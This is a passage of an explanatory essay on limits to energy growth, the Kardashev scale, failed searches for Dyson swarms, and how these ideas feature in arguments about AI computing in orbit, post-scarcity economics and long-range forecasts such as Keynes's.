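Energy use can grow at 2% a year until the civilization's radius reaches 150 light years. At the assumed density of stars, that would take roughly 2,100 years, and the civilization would then have about 56,000 times the Sun's output, compared with about 100 billion times for a galaxy. After that, the growth rate has to fall, however good the technology. At a radius of 1,000 light years, it can be no more than 0.3% a year.

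Kardashev's date for Type III is impossible. If energy use grew 1% a year, the edge of the civilization's territory would have to be moving outward at the speed of light after about 4,400 years, when it was 300 light years from home. Murphy points out that light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a civilization that started on one planet could not be using all the galaxy's stars 5,800 years later.

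### Growing richer on the same energy

If energy use has to level off, the economy may still be able to grow. Abbot and Malani start from an identity. Total energy use equals population times output per person, divided by output per unit of energy. The growth rates are therefore related as follows:

energy growth = population growth + growth in output per person − growth in output per unit of energy.

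From 1965 to 2020, energy use grew by 2.07% a year, which equals population growth (1.54%) plus growth in average income (1.73%) minus growth in output per unit of energy (1.2%). If population stayed constant and output per unit of energy kept rising by 1.2% a year, average income could also grow by 1.2% a year with no increase in energy use. That is about two thirds of the recent rate, and it would triple incomes in a little over 90 years. If income kept growing by 1.73% instead, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year, and the waste-heat limit would be more than a thousand years away.

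Murphy doubts that output per unit of energy can keep rising. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Murphy also doubts that the economy could keep growing through services that need hardly any energy or materials. If half the economy depends on physical resources when their use stops growing, and the whole economy then grows tenfold each century, the physical part shrinks to 5% of the total after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because people cannot live without them and one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

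Something can be essential and still be free, as air is. Economic growth can continue even if energy keeps its share of spending. The price of energy can rise along with incomes, as the price of land often does, while people go on getting more of other things.

Murphy has a stronger case if energy is hard to replace. In the imaginary economy where energy makes up 5% of costs, the elasticity of substitution determines how far total output can rise if the energy supply stays fixed while everything else grows without limit. If the elasticity is 0.5, output can rise at most twentyfold. At 0.6, which is close to what the demand studies cited by Vernon and Dourado imply, it can rise about ninetyfold. At 1 or more, there is no ceiling. On the available estimates, a fixed energy supply would probably allow a lot of growth but eventually stop it, unless people kept finding ways to do more with each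 joule.

Output per unit of energy can also rise without better machines. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets a basketball game on one court entertain millions of people instead of a few thousand. Output per unit of energy also rises when people spend a larger share of their money on things that take little energy to provide. The theoretical limits on the efficiency of motors and lamps do not apply to either change, but nobody knows how long such changes can continue. When Abbot and Malani modeled productivity as depending on population and on how hard new ideas are to find, waste heat stopped growth within a few hundred years under some plausible assumptions and never stopped it under others.

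The atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett is much more pessimistic. He argues that the rate at which civilization uses energy has a fixed relationship to the sum of its past economic output. If so, even an economy with constant annual output would need more energy each year, because the sum would keep rising. But a relationship that held while both quantities were growing may not hold when energy becomes scarce, because people then have much more reason to save it.

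*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) adds waste heat to a model of the kind economists use to study climate change. In the model, higher temperatures reduce both output and productivity growth. In the long run, output can grow only as fast as the heat released per unit of output falls. Curtis and Lugauer assume that heat per unit of output falls by 0.4% a year and that technology otherwise improves by 1.9% a year. Under these assumptions, waste heat costs the economy less than 1% of its output in 2100, 19% in 2200 and 67% in 2300.

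These losses are probably too high, because people in the model keep saving and inventing in the same way however hot it gets. The assumed 0.4% annual fall in heat per unit of output is also only a third of the improvement in output per unit of energy that Abbot and Malani found. If the fall is 1% a year instead, the loss in 2300 is 19%. If it is 2%, faster than technology raises output, waste heat never warms the planet enough to do any damage.

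## Have astronomers found any civilization that uses the power of a star?

Astronomers have found no such civilization so far. Corbet (2025) reports in *A Less Terrifying Universe* that no search for alien technology has produced a definite detection. Observations published in 2026 have ruled out two recent candidates.

This matters for forecasts because other civilizations could have had plenty of time to reach the higher levels of the Kardashev scale. If humanity's energy use grew 2% a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,500 years, and the galaxy is about 13 billion years old. *The Search for Technosignatures* cites an estimate that 75% of the stars in the part of the galaxy suited to life are older than the Sun. If technological societies were common and usually kept growing, some should have surrounded their stars with energy collectors long ago.

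A civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart used similar reasoning to argue that humanity is alone in the Milky Way, since a single spacefaring species would have settled all of it by now. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) extends this argument to other galaxies, most of which should be either empty of spacefaring species or full of them. It therefore recommends looking for Type III civilizations in other galaxies and, in case Hart was wrong, for Type II civilizations in our own.

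### Dyson's argument about heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might break up its planets to build a swarm of objects that caught all of its star's light. Once the swarm's temperature was steady, it would give off as much energy as it took in, mostly as heat. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, estimates that a swarm as far from a Sun-like star as the Earth is from the Sun would have a temperature of about 300 kelvin, or 27°C. An object that warm glows at infrared wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, about twenty times longer than those of visible light.

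Even a partial swarm would be conspicuous in the infrared. Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, model a star at 4,000 kelvin whose swarm captures 15% of its light and releases it at 255 kelvin. The star's visible light would dim by only 15%, but by their formula it would look about 30 times brighter at 12 micrometres and 135 times brighter at 22. (They give a figure of almost 600, from an approximation that is accurate only at longer wavelengths.)

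This method could detect a civilization that sends no signals, and astronomers don't have to guess what the civilization does with its energy. It would work even if the civilization did not use starlight. Wright and colleagues calculate that feeding a spinning black hole as much matter as Jupiter contains could supply about as much power as the Sun for five billion years. That power would also end up as heat.

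The main difficulty is dust, which absorbs starlight and gives it off again in the infrared, much as a swarm would. Many young and dying stars have thick clouds of it.

### A million stars and a hundred thousand galaxies

Carrigan used data from IRAS, an infrared satellite that surveyed 96% of the sky in 1983 and recorded about 250,000 sources. From a catalogue of spectra for 11,224 of these sources, Carrigan kept those with estimated temperatures between 100 and 600 kelvin, discarded types of spectra unlike the smooth glow of a warm object, and examined most of the remaining 1,527 in detail. This left very few candidates, all of them ambiguous. The search could have detected a complete swarm around a Sun-like star up to 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light years) away. About a million such stars lie within that distance.

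Griffith and colleagues looked for whole galaxies with too much infrared light. They used WISE, a later satellite about a thousand times more sensitive than IRAS, which could distinguish the shapes of about 100,000 galaxies. The only similar search previously published in a refereed journal had covered 163 galaxies. Their model treated each galaxy as old stars plus alien waste heat, so any glow from dust counted as possible waste heat. Even so, no galaxy appeared to have more than 85% of its starlight converted to heat. Fifty appeared to have more than 50% converted. Griffith and colleagues think these are natural galaxies that are forming many stars, though they had not checked this rigorously.

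The limit is looser for civilizations that get energy from sources other than starlight. A galaxy in which 85% of the starlight has become heat gives off 85 units of heat for every 15 of starlight. If the civilization blocked no starlight, the same ratio would mean it used 85/15, or about 5.7, times as much power as the galaxy's stars produced.

A Type III civilization could also use too little power for this search to rule it out. A Type 3.0 civilization on Sagan's scale uses 10^36 watts, only about 4% to 11% of the Milky Way's output. In a dusty spiral galaxy, that much extra heat would be hard to tell from the natural glow.

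### Seven candidates and the galaxies behind them

The best-known recent candidates come from *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), which searched for partial Dyson swarms around about five million stars within 300 parsecs. Suazo and colleagues combined infrared data from WISE with measurements of the stars' distances and visible light. WISE had detected about 320,000 of the stars at both 12 and 22 micrometres. They compared these with 220,745 models of stars whose swarms captured at least 10% of their light, and 11,243 of the stars fitted a model.

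A neural network then removed stars in glowing clouds of gas and dust. Further checks removed stars that seemed young, variable or double, and a test of signal strength left 368. Suazo and colleagues inspected images of all 368. In 328 images, the star blended with a neighbouring object, and another 33 were irregular or cloudy. This left seven stars, labelled A to G.

All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, dim, red stars. If the infrared light came from swarms, the swarms would be capturing between 3% and 16% of their stars' light. Candidate D had the highest share, but its star is at most about 3% as bright as the Sun, so a civilization there would score about 1.8 on the Kardashev scale. Suazo and colleagues warned that it was premature to assume any of the seven had a swarm.

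The extra infrared light could have come from a galaxy behind the star. WISE images are blurry, spreading a point of light over about 6 arcseconds at a wavelength of 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some distant galaxies are full of hot dust, which makes them bright in the infrared and very faint in visible light. If one lay almost directly behind an M dwarf, WISE would record the two as a single star with too much infrared.

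In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources within 5 arcseconds of candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs rarely produce detectable steady radio emission, but some galaxies do. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) identified the source near G as a galaxy with an active black hole at its centre.

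The James Webb Space Telescope observed D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that a galaxy appears about one arcsecond from each star. A swarm at the estimated temperature would be so close to its star that the two would appear as a single point in Webb's images. The galaxy near D supplies about 98% of the light Webb recorded at 15 micrometres, and neither star shows any clear excess of its own.

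*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* examines older images of the other candidates and of three newer ones, H, I and J (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026).

| Candidates | Likely source of the extra infrared, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D and E | Background galaxies, seen by Webb |
| G | Background galaxy, identified by radio telescopes |
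| B and C | Very probably background galaxies |
| A | Probably a background galaxy almost exactly behind the star |
| F, H and J | Unclear, with some signs of a background galaxy |
| I | Unknown |

The lack of evidence against candidate I is only weak support for it. Ren and colleagues also found no clear sign of contamination in the older data on candidate D, where Webb later found a galaxy.

Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only about two stars. They estimated that roughly one star in 90,000 would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and multiplied this by the 200,000 stars with strong enough infrared signals. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that the calculation should start from all five million stars, because some of the 200,000 may have had strong signals only because of a galaxy behind them. That gives about 60 cases, although other checks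 would have caught many of them.

### What astronomers would have missed

None of these searches could have detected a civilization like ours. Wright and colleagues estimate that humanity's energy use adds about 0.01% to the heat the Earth receives from sunlight. Even a civilization that used all the sunlight reaching its planet would capture about one part in two billion of its star's output. The swarms Suazo and colleagues modelled in their main search captured at least 10%, a Kardashev score of about 1.96 for a star like the Sun. The searches would therefore have missed civilizations across nearly the whole range between humanity's score of 0.73 and Type II.

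Astronomers could also have missed some very large civilizations. Suazo and colleagues rejected variable stars, so they might have discarded a swarm with panels big enough to make its star flicker. They also looked only for swarms between 100 and 700 kelvin, and would have missed a civilization that released its heat at a much lower temperature, perhaps to get more computing from each joule.

Many swarms could exist farther away. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres*, counted the stars whose colours and brightness would fit a swarm at about 300 kelvin that captured 90% of its star's light. Within 100 parsecs, fewer than 2 stars in 100,000 fitted. For 290 million stars within 5,000 parsecs, the limit was 8 in 10,000, which would allow more than 200,000 swarms. Most or all of the stars that fitted probably have natural explanations,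 but the data could not rule them out individually.

The result for galaxies is stronger. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none with a civilization that turned more than 85% of the starlight into heat. If 3 in every 100,000 galaxies had one, the survey would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, so the true share is probably lower.

### Why has nobody turned up?

The share of galaxies with such a civilization depends on how often technological societies arise and how often they go on to use most of their galaxy's light. If only one galaxy in a million ever produced a technological society, Griffith and colleagues would probably have found nothing even if every such society went on to use most of its galaxy's light. But if a typical galaxy had 100,000 of these societies, fewer than about one in three billion of them could have done this.

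Hart's explanation is that technological societies are extremely rare. It fits the evidence, but *The Search for Technosignatures* objects that astronomers have barely begun to search for the probes and other traces that Hart assumed they would have noticed. If Hart was right, we can learn almost nothing about humanity's future from the failure to find other societies, because few or none exist.

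Another possibility is that societies are common but their energy use levels off because of waste heat, the speed of light or a lack of reasons to use more. Such societies might still travel between stars. Griffith and colleagues note that humanity's most distant probes have covered about one part in a few thousand of the distance to the nearest star, while its solar panels would have to cover about 10^17 times their present area to enclose the Sun. By that rough comparison, a society could reach other stars long before it could enclose its own, and a galaxy full of small settlements would look natural from far away.

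Large civilizations might also use energy in ways that astronomers do not look for. They could send it away as neutrinos or in narrow beams, or, like the characters in Egan's *Diaspora*, use it so efficiently that they need very little. Any explanation that depends on unusual choices has to apply to nearly every civilization, since one exception could fill a galaxy with swarms.

Corbet proposes that the galaxy has a modest number of civilizations, all of which reach a limit not far above our own technology. They build no Dyson swarms, because they cannot or have no use for so much power. They may send out probes, but stop when they keep finding societies like themselves and begin to worry that self-copying machines could become dangerous. Corbet admits that this may be the weakest part of the argument, because it requires either enough civilizations to make exploration boring or a universal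 decision not to send self-copying probes. The discovery of a single Dyson swarm would disprove the account.

A physical limit would be a better explanation than boredom, since it would affect every civilization whatever its members were like. Corbet's evidence for such a limit is thin, though. Energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, and some research suggests that new papers and patents are less disruptive than older ones. But world energy use is still growing, and no known law of physics rules out a Dyson swarm. A few decades of slower progress would not show that technology is close to a permanent limit.

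### What this suggests about humanity

The searches count most heavily against the idea that technological societies are common and nearly always keep growing. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* argues that thermodynamics drives all such societies towards using the power of a galaxy, which is hard to believe unless they are extraordinarily rare or very young.

The evidence about Type II is much weaker. Corbet suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that the Milky Way might have about 100,000 civilizations. That is one for every million of its 100 billion stars, so a sample of five million stars would contain about five. If all five had built swarms that astronomers could detect, the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. If only one civilization in five had done so, the chance would be 37%. If Corbet's guess is right, finding no swarms would make it unlikely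 that every civilization reaches Type II, but a large minority still could.

The failure to find such civilizations is also not good evidence that humanity is heading for disaster. At a distance of 1,000 light years, a society that destroyed itself at our level of energy use would look the same in these surveys as one that lived comfortably at that level for a million years. The physical limits on growth are a better guide to our future energy use than the lack of detections, because they apply to us even if nobody else exists.

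A single confirmed Dyson swarm would show that a society can use the power of a star. If it were the only one among the five million stars searched, it would suggest, very roughly, that the galaxy has another 20,000.

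## How are the two ideas used to argue about AI, space industry and the long-term future?

As far as astronomers can tell, nobody is using the light of the stars. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that this is an enormous loss, because an advanced civilization could use the light to support people living good lives.

### Lives that starlight could support

Bostrom's calculation concerns the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He takes it to contain about 10^13 stars and assumes that a civilization could build a computer around each one that performs 10^42 operations per second. Simulating a human mind, he estimates, takes at most 10^17. The number of minds that could exist at once is then

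10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38.

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also estimates that the supercluster could hold 10^23 biological people, assuming ten billion could live around each star.

These figures are upper bounds on how many people will ever live at one time, and physics seems to allow them. Dividing the Sun's output by 10^42 gives about 4 × 10^−16 joules for each operation, more than 100,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. But a modern logic gate uses slightly more than 4 × 10^−16 joules to switch once, and a single multiplication takes thousands of switches, so the computers would have to be far more efficient than ours. The biological estimate hardly depends on starlight. At 485 watts each, the lowest estimate for a decent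 life, the Sun's output would be enough for almost 10^24 people, so ten billion would leave nearly all of it unused.

If settlers reach every star in the supercluster a century later than they could have, an extra century of each star's light goes unused. This is true even though settling the supercluster would take far longer than a century, since light itself takes more than 100 million years to cross it.

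Calling this a loss relies on the moral premise that the world is worse for lacking happy people who could have existed. Total utilitarians accept this premise because they want the largest total well-being. Many people think someone who is never born is deprived of nothing. Bostrom also considers utilitarians who count only the people who exist anyway. These utilitarians have more reason to want fast progress, because people alive now can benefit only from technology that arrives in their lifetimes. They also have reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill those people.

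Bostrom thinks total utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the possible future lives, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of them. The cut is therefore worth as much as avoiding ten million years of delay. This conclusion would hold even if 10^38 were too high by a factor of a trillion, because the number of lives cancels out of the comparison.

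The number matters a great deal in comparisons between the far future and people alive today. A one in 10^20 chance of securing a single century of 10^38 lives has an expected value of 10^18 lives, over a hundred million times the present population. By this reasoning, a tiny improvement in the odds could justify almost any sacrifice now. This conclusion is a good reason to distrust the multiplication, especially since nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a civilization will get anywhere near the bound.

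### A million computers in orbit

In January 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres for AI. SpaceX described the project as "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (Fortune, 2026). The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) repeated the phrase and cited Kardashev's 1964 paper in a footnote. The FCC approved the application in November. According to Imperatrice's *Civilisation de Kardachev de type II* (2026), the FCC itself now says the project promises to bring humanity closer to Type II.

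SpaceX's practical case for AI computing in orbit has little to do with the Kardashev scale. Its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) argues that demand for AI computing is surging, that sunlight is abundant in orbit, that satellites can shed heat by radiation, and that reusable rockets will be able to launch millions of tonnes a year. Scientific American quotes the company's forecast that space will be the cheapest place to generate AI computing "within a few years". SpaceX adds Type II as a further goal, but the forecast could be right even if nobody ever builds a Dyson swarm.

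As Converge Digest reports, SpaceX described a scenario in which it launches a million tonnes of satellites a year and each tonne supplies 100 kilowatts of computing. That would add 100 gigawatts, or 0.1 terawatts, every year. The first year's launches would raise humanity's Kardashev index by

log10(19.1/19.0) / 10 ≈ 0.0002.

Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the total capacity of all one million satellites at 120 gigawatts, which would raise *K* by 0.0003. Ordinary growth in world energy use raised *K* by about three times as much in 2025. Still, by Gurses's estimate, 120 gigawatts is about as much power as all the world's data centres used that year.

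Adding 100 gigawatts a year would take 10^15 years to reach Type II, about 70,000 times the present age of the universe. That assumes the satellites never wear out; if each lasted five years, the total would level off at 500 gigawatts. Only a growing launch rate could bring Type II closer, but satellites near the Earth would soon be intercepting all the sunlight available there. A complete shell at 2,000 kilometres, the height of the plan's highest orbits, would block all sunlight from the Earth and intercept about 3 × 10^17 watts.

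In June 2026 Musk suggested a much larger target. According to Semana's *Reemplazarán a los dólares* (2026), he posted that AI running on a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy (a millionth, in the headline) would be far more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

| | Power (watts) | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 2025 | 1.90 × 10^13 | 0.7279 |
| With 100 gigawatts of satellites added | 1.91 × 10^13 | 0.7281 |
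| Complete shell 2,000 km above the Earth | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.15 |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^20 | 1.46 |
| Sagan's Type II | 10^26 | 2.00 |

Musk's claim about intelligence is very safe as a bound. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a millionth of the Sun's output would supply 48 gigawatts for every person alive. Computers could therefore be two billion times less efficient than brains and still match all human brains combined, provided someone knew how to write the software. But that much power is 20 million times what humanity uses now, and growth of 2% a year would take about 840 years to reach it.

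Cooling is a common objection to the nearer plan, since a vacuum has no air to carry heat away, but it adds weight and cost without making the project impossible. Brookings, an American think tank, cites a calculation that a single orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiator, or about 200,000 square metres. A radiator of that size could shed nearly 200 megawatts of heat if it were at 27°C and both sides faced cold space. One of SpaceX's satellites would average 120 kilowatts and need about 130 square metres of radiator, roughly a third of the area of its solar panels.

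Earth's shadow would also interrupt the satellites' solar power. In the layout SpaceX gave as an example, half of the 998,240 satellites have orbits tilted by about 30 degrees to the equator. These would pass through the shadow on every orbit, for up to about a third of the time, and would need batteries or have to stop working there. The other half would stay in sunlight most of the time by following the boundary between day and night, if SpaceX chose the timing of their orbits well.

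The project would also use orbital space, which cheap energy does not make plentiful. Amazon, which has its own satellites, objected that a "wall of satellites" would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that its system would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, a figure it calculated by treating each orbital plane as a ring one kilometre thick. The geometry is right, but the risk of collision depends on how often satellites cross each other's paths, which can happen very often even in a small volume.

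In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX called the benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative" but asked for an exemption from FCC deadlines, which normally require a company to launch half of such a system within six years and all of it within nine. SpaceX argued that the deadlines exist to stop companies from hoarding radio frequencies and that it wanted no exclusive right to any, so the request does not necessarily show doubt about its forecast. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), the company must start launching by November 2033, have 10% of the satellites up by 2035 and half by November 2038. Half a million satellites would raise *K* by about 0.0001, and launching them would be a very demanding target, since SpaceX has about 11,000 in orbit now.

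### Cheap goods and the end of money

Semana also reports that Musk expects money to become less important and more fundamental resources to take its place. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he had predicted that currency would become irrelevant but that electricity and mass would still be limited. He recommended Banks's Culture novels as a picture of such a future.

The qualification undermines the prediction. If people want more electricity than there is, it has to be allocated somehow, whether by a market, by rationing or by the owner of the power station. People who traded kilowatt-hours for houses and haircuts would be using kilowatt-hours as money. Frase's socialism, which has tradable permits for energy and materials, works much like this, and Frase classed it as a future with scarce resources. Musk's prediction is therefore better understood as a change of currency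 than as the end of scarcity, and whoever owned the power supply would start out rich.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made a more careful forecast. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so most things will get much cheaper as AI and robots take over the work. In *Three Observations* (2025), he expected the prices of many goods to fall sharply, but thought the prices of luxury goods and land might rise even more sharply. The rise in land prices resembles the case in Song's model where people have had enough of automated goods and bid up the price of land instead. Altman's forecast also depends on competition. Without it, prices could stay high, as in Frase's rentism.

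Musk and Altman differ most on ownership. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would bring a "universal high income", with no shortage of goods or services. His prediction leaves open who would own the machines and why the owners would share what they produced. In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed taxing large US companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and US landowners 2.5% of the value of their land, payable in cash. A national fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult citizen. Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade.

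Altman's plan addresses scarcity rents directly by giving everyone part of the income from land and companies. If large companies paid the tax by issuing new shares, and existing shareholders acquired none of them, those shareholders would own half of each company after about 28 years. They would have strong reasons to oppose the tax, and perhaps enough money to defeat it. The plan would also do nothing for a worker in Kenya who lost a job to an American company's software. By 2025 Altman was less definite. He said that the balance of power between capital and labour might require early intervention, and suggested giving everyone a computing budget, but thought that making AI as cheap as possible might be enough.

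Some opponents of growth agree with much of this. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose a wealth tax and a universal basic income in case AI causes mass unemployment. They argue that without these measures, inequality would rise and people could not afford what the machines made. They differ from Altman mainly in wanting to limit the total resources the economy uses.

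### Does entropy push civilizations up the scale?

Bostrom, Musk and Altman all describe things that people might choose to do, whereas *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* makes a forecast that hardly depends on choice. Its main evidence comes from an experiment at the University of Illinois, where physicists suspended tiny silver wires or flakes in a vial of alcohol, inserted two electrodes and applied a high voltage. The particles joined into a chain that carried current and turned electrical energy into heat. When the physicists connected two vials to the same supply, usually only one developed a good chain. Once it did, the voltage across both vials dropped, leaving too little to assemble a chain in the other.

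A resistor in the supply circuit limited the current. If the supply has voltage *V*, the resistor has resistance *R*ₛ and the chain has resistance *R*, then

heat produced in the chain per second = *V*²*R* / (*R* + *R*ₛ)²,

heat produced in the whole circuit per second = *V*² / (*R* + *R*ₛ).

The chain produces the most heat when its resistance equals the resistor's, and the whole circuit then produces half its possible maximum. As the chain's resistance falls below that level, the total heat keeps rising, but most of it comes from the resistor. The physicists compare this shift with the Kardashev scale, which measures the energy a civilization uses outside its members' bodies.

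They explain the result by a proposed general law that a system with a source of energy follows whichever available path produces entropy fastest, within its constraints. They suggest that natural selection is one example and that the same law may drive civilizations up the Kardashev scale. They also acknowledge that physicists still dispute such principles and that some have published counterexamples.

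Even if the law is true, we can't use it to predict what a society will do unless we already know the constraints. In the vial, these are a voltage, a resistor and some alcohol. For a society, they include its laws, prices, inventions and treaties, and what its members want, and a forecast would have to predict all of these. Coal lay underground for about 300 million years, although burning it at any point would have produced entropy. A government can decide to leave it there without violating any law of physics. Icelanders use about 14 times as much energy per person as Costa Ricans, although the same laws of thermodynamics apply in both countries.

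Solar power weakens the argument further. Most of the sunlight a panel catches would have become heat anyway, at about the same temperature. Using it first produces hardly any extra entropy, so the law does little to favour building solar-powered factories on a planet. It would favour a Dyson swarm more strongly, because the swarm would catch light that would otherwise have travelled on through space. But starlight went unused for billions of years before anyone could think of a swarm, so something other than entropy has to explain how and when one gets built.

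Competition is a more plausible driver. A frugal society might lose out to neighbours that use more energy, just as one vial deprives the other of voltage. This is a serious argument where societies compete for the same oil field, or where more power wins wars. It is much weaker where they draw on separate supplies, since one country's solar panels do not reduce the sunlight reaching its neighbours. How well a society uses its energy also matters, and a country with better computers may beat one with more power stations. In other star systems, an expanding society could eventually take resources that others wanted. But humanity has no known rivals there, so competition could push it towards Type II only if groups of humans competed with each other, which they could agree not to do.

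### Objections to growth and to hype

O'Neill and colleagues think that choosing growth would be a mistake. They argue from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. In AI research, the "alignment problem" is the difficulty of making AI systems act as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the economy has to be aligned first, because an AI developed in an economy organized around endless growth is likely to pursue it too. They cite research finding that humanity has crossed seven of nine environmental limits, called planetary boundaries, while billions of people cannot meet their basic needs.

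Their main targets include effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible. They say its supporters believe that human wants are infinite and that intelligence and energy use should keep increasing each other without limit. O'Neill and colleagues reply that if AI made the economy grow explosively, the rebound effect would outweigh any gain in efficiency. They propose caps on resource use and an economy that aims to provide enough for everyone rather than produce as much as possible.

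A cap would address the rebound problem directly, because total use could not rise above it however cheap a product became. But the claim that growth would outweigh efficiency gains depends on the growth being explosive, since modern rebounds are usually well below 100%. O'Neill and colleagues also rely on the kind of extrapolation that makes their opponents' forecasts doubtful. They take the finding that the difficulty of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and project that AI in 2030 will be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, a 2023 model. They warn, however, that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

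Supporters of growth can reply that billions of people still need more than they have, and that moving industry into space would allow growth with less damage to the Earth. SpaceX makes this case for its satellites, which it says would reduce emissions and leave more land undisturbed. The argument is good for heat and land, but the rockets still leave from the Earth and the satellites burn up in its atmosphere. If a million satellites each lasted five years, 200,000 would come down every year. SpaceX accepts that the effects need study and plans to launch in phases to measure them. It also argued that US environmental law did not require the FCC to review these effects.

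Another objection is that these promises are set too far in the future for anyone to check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilization at some vague, distant time. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype can attract money and attention for decades because it has no clear deadline. It is also harder to show that a vague promise has failed than a specific one. If a company promises insulin and the insulin doesn't work, the company has clearly failed. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital firms benefit from this uncertainty, and that it lets private companies present themselves as the guardians of humanity's future while avoiding democratic control.

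SpaceX's "first step" towards Type II fits the description well. No number of satellites could disprove the claim, because the next step has no date. SpaceX also had a reason to encourage such hopes, since it sold shares to the public in June 2026 and, Ars Technica reports, has staked most of its future value on orbital data centres. But anyone will be able to check the launch deadlines of 2033, 2035 and 2038, and the forecast that computing will soon be cheapest in space.

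The proponents' best reply is that a motive to exaggerate does not make a promise false, and that some of their predictions about AI can already be tested. O'Neill and colleagues, who are not enthusiasts themselves, cite an assessment of general intelligence on which GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% two years later. This progress makes Belsunces Gonçalves's doubts about whether artificial general intelligence is feasible look weaker. But higher test scores do little to support the much larger claims about stars and the end of money, so the criticism still applies to those.

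Belsunces Gonçalves also treats longtermism, the view that the far future should be a central moral concern, as part of a programme to free technology from regulation. Some investors do use it that way, but Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* supports nearly the opposite position. Someone who accepts his argument should be willing to delay settling space by millions of years if the delay made extinction even slightly less likely. A regulator could therefore cite the paper in support of delaying a dangerous technology by ten years.

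## How have long-range predictions of this kind turned out?

Keynes's forecast of abundance is the easiest to check, because he gave a number and a date. He expected people in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as well off in 2030 as in 1930. With a few years left, output per person is roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and six times in the United States. Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* also puts Switzerland at about six. The economist Jörg Bibow, who revisited *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 2024, thinks the rich countries have exceeded Keynes's range, but these three are well within it.

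### An income forecast that came true

Keynes's growth forecast was bolder than it looks now. In *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of assessments edited by Pecchi and Piga, Boldrin and Levine point out that British growth had been very slow since 1914 and that income per head had even fallen slightly. Anyone who extended the previous fifteen years would have predicted stagnation. Keynes used a much longer trend, and expected it to continue because capital and technology were both still improving. Von Hoerner's 1975 forecast of world energy use relied on the recent trend. Growth of 7% a year would have multiplied energy use by 29 in fifty years. Actual growth was close to 2% a year, which multiplies it by less than three over the same period.

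Keynes also set conditions that could have excused a failed prediction. He claimed that the economic problem could be solved within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and world population has since quadrupled, but incomes in the rich countries still rose as he expected. Growth may have been sturdier than he thought, or he may have been partly lucky, and we can't tell which from a single success.

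Keynes's forecast covered only Europe and North America. In Pecchi and Piga's collection, Fabrizio Zilibotti extends the test to as many as 127 countries. Population-weighted income per head grew by 2.9% a year between 1950 and 2000, enough to quadruple it in half the time Keynes allowed. Much of that growth took place in Asia. In 2000 the average income in sub-Saharan Africa was only about 6% of the average in the rich countries, so hundreds of millions of people had nothing like abundance even though the world average had beaten Keynes's forecast.

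Another of Keynes's predictions has come true, though later than he expected. He thought that within his lifetime people might be able to do all the work of farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual effort. In 1930 those industries employed nearly half of American workers. They now employ about a tenth and produce far more. But most of the workers no longer needed there took jobs in hospitals, schools, shops and offices, so most of the labour saved, which might have made a fifteen-hour week possible, went into services.

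### Where the free time went

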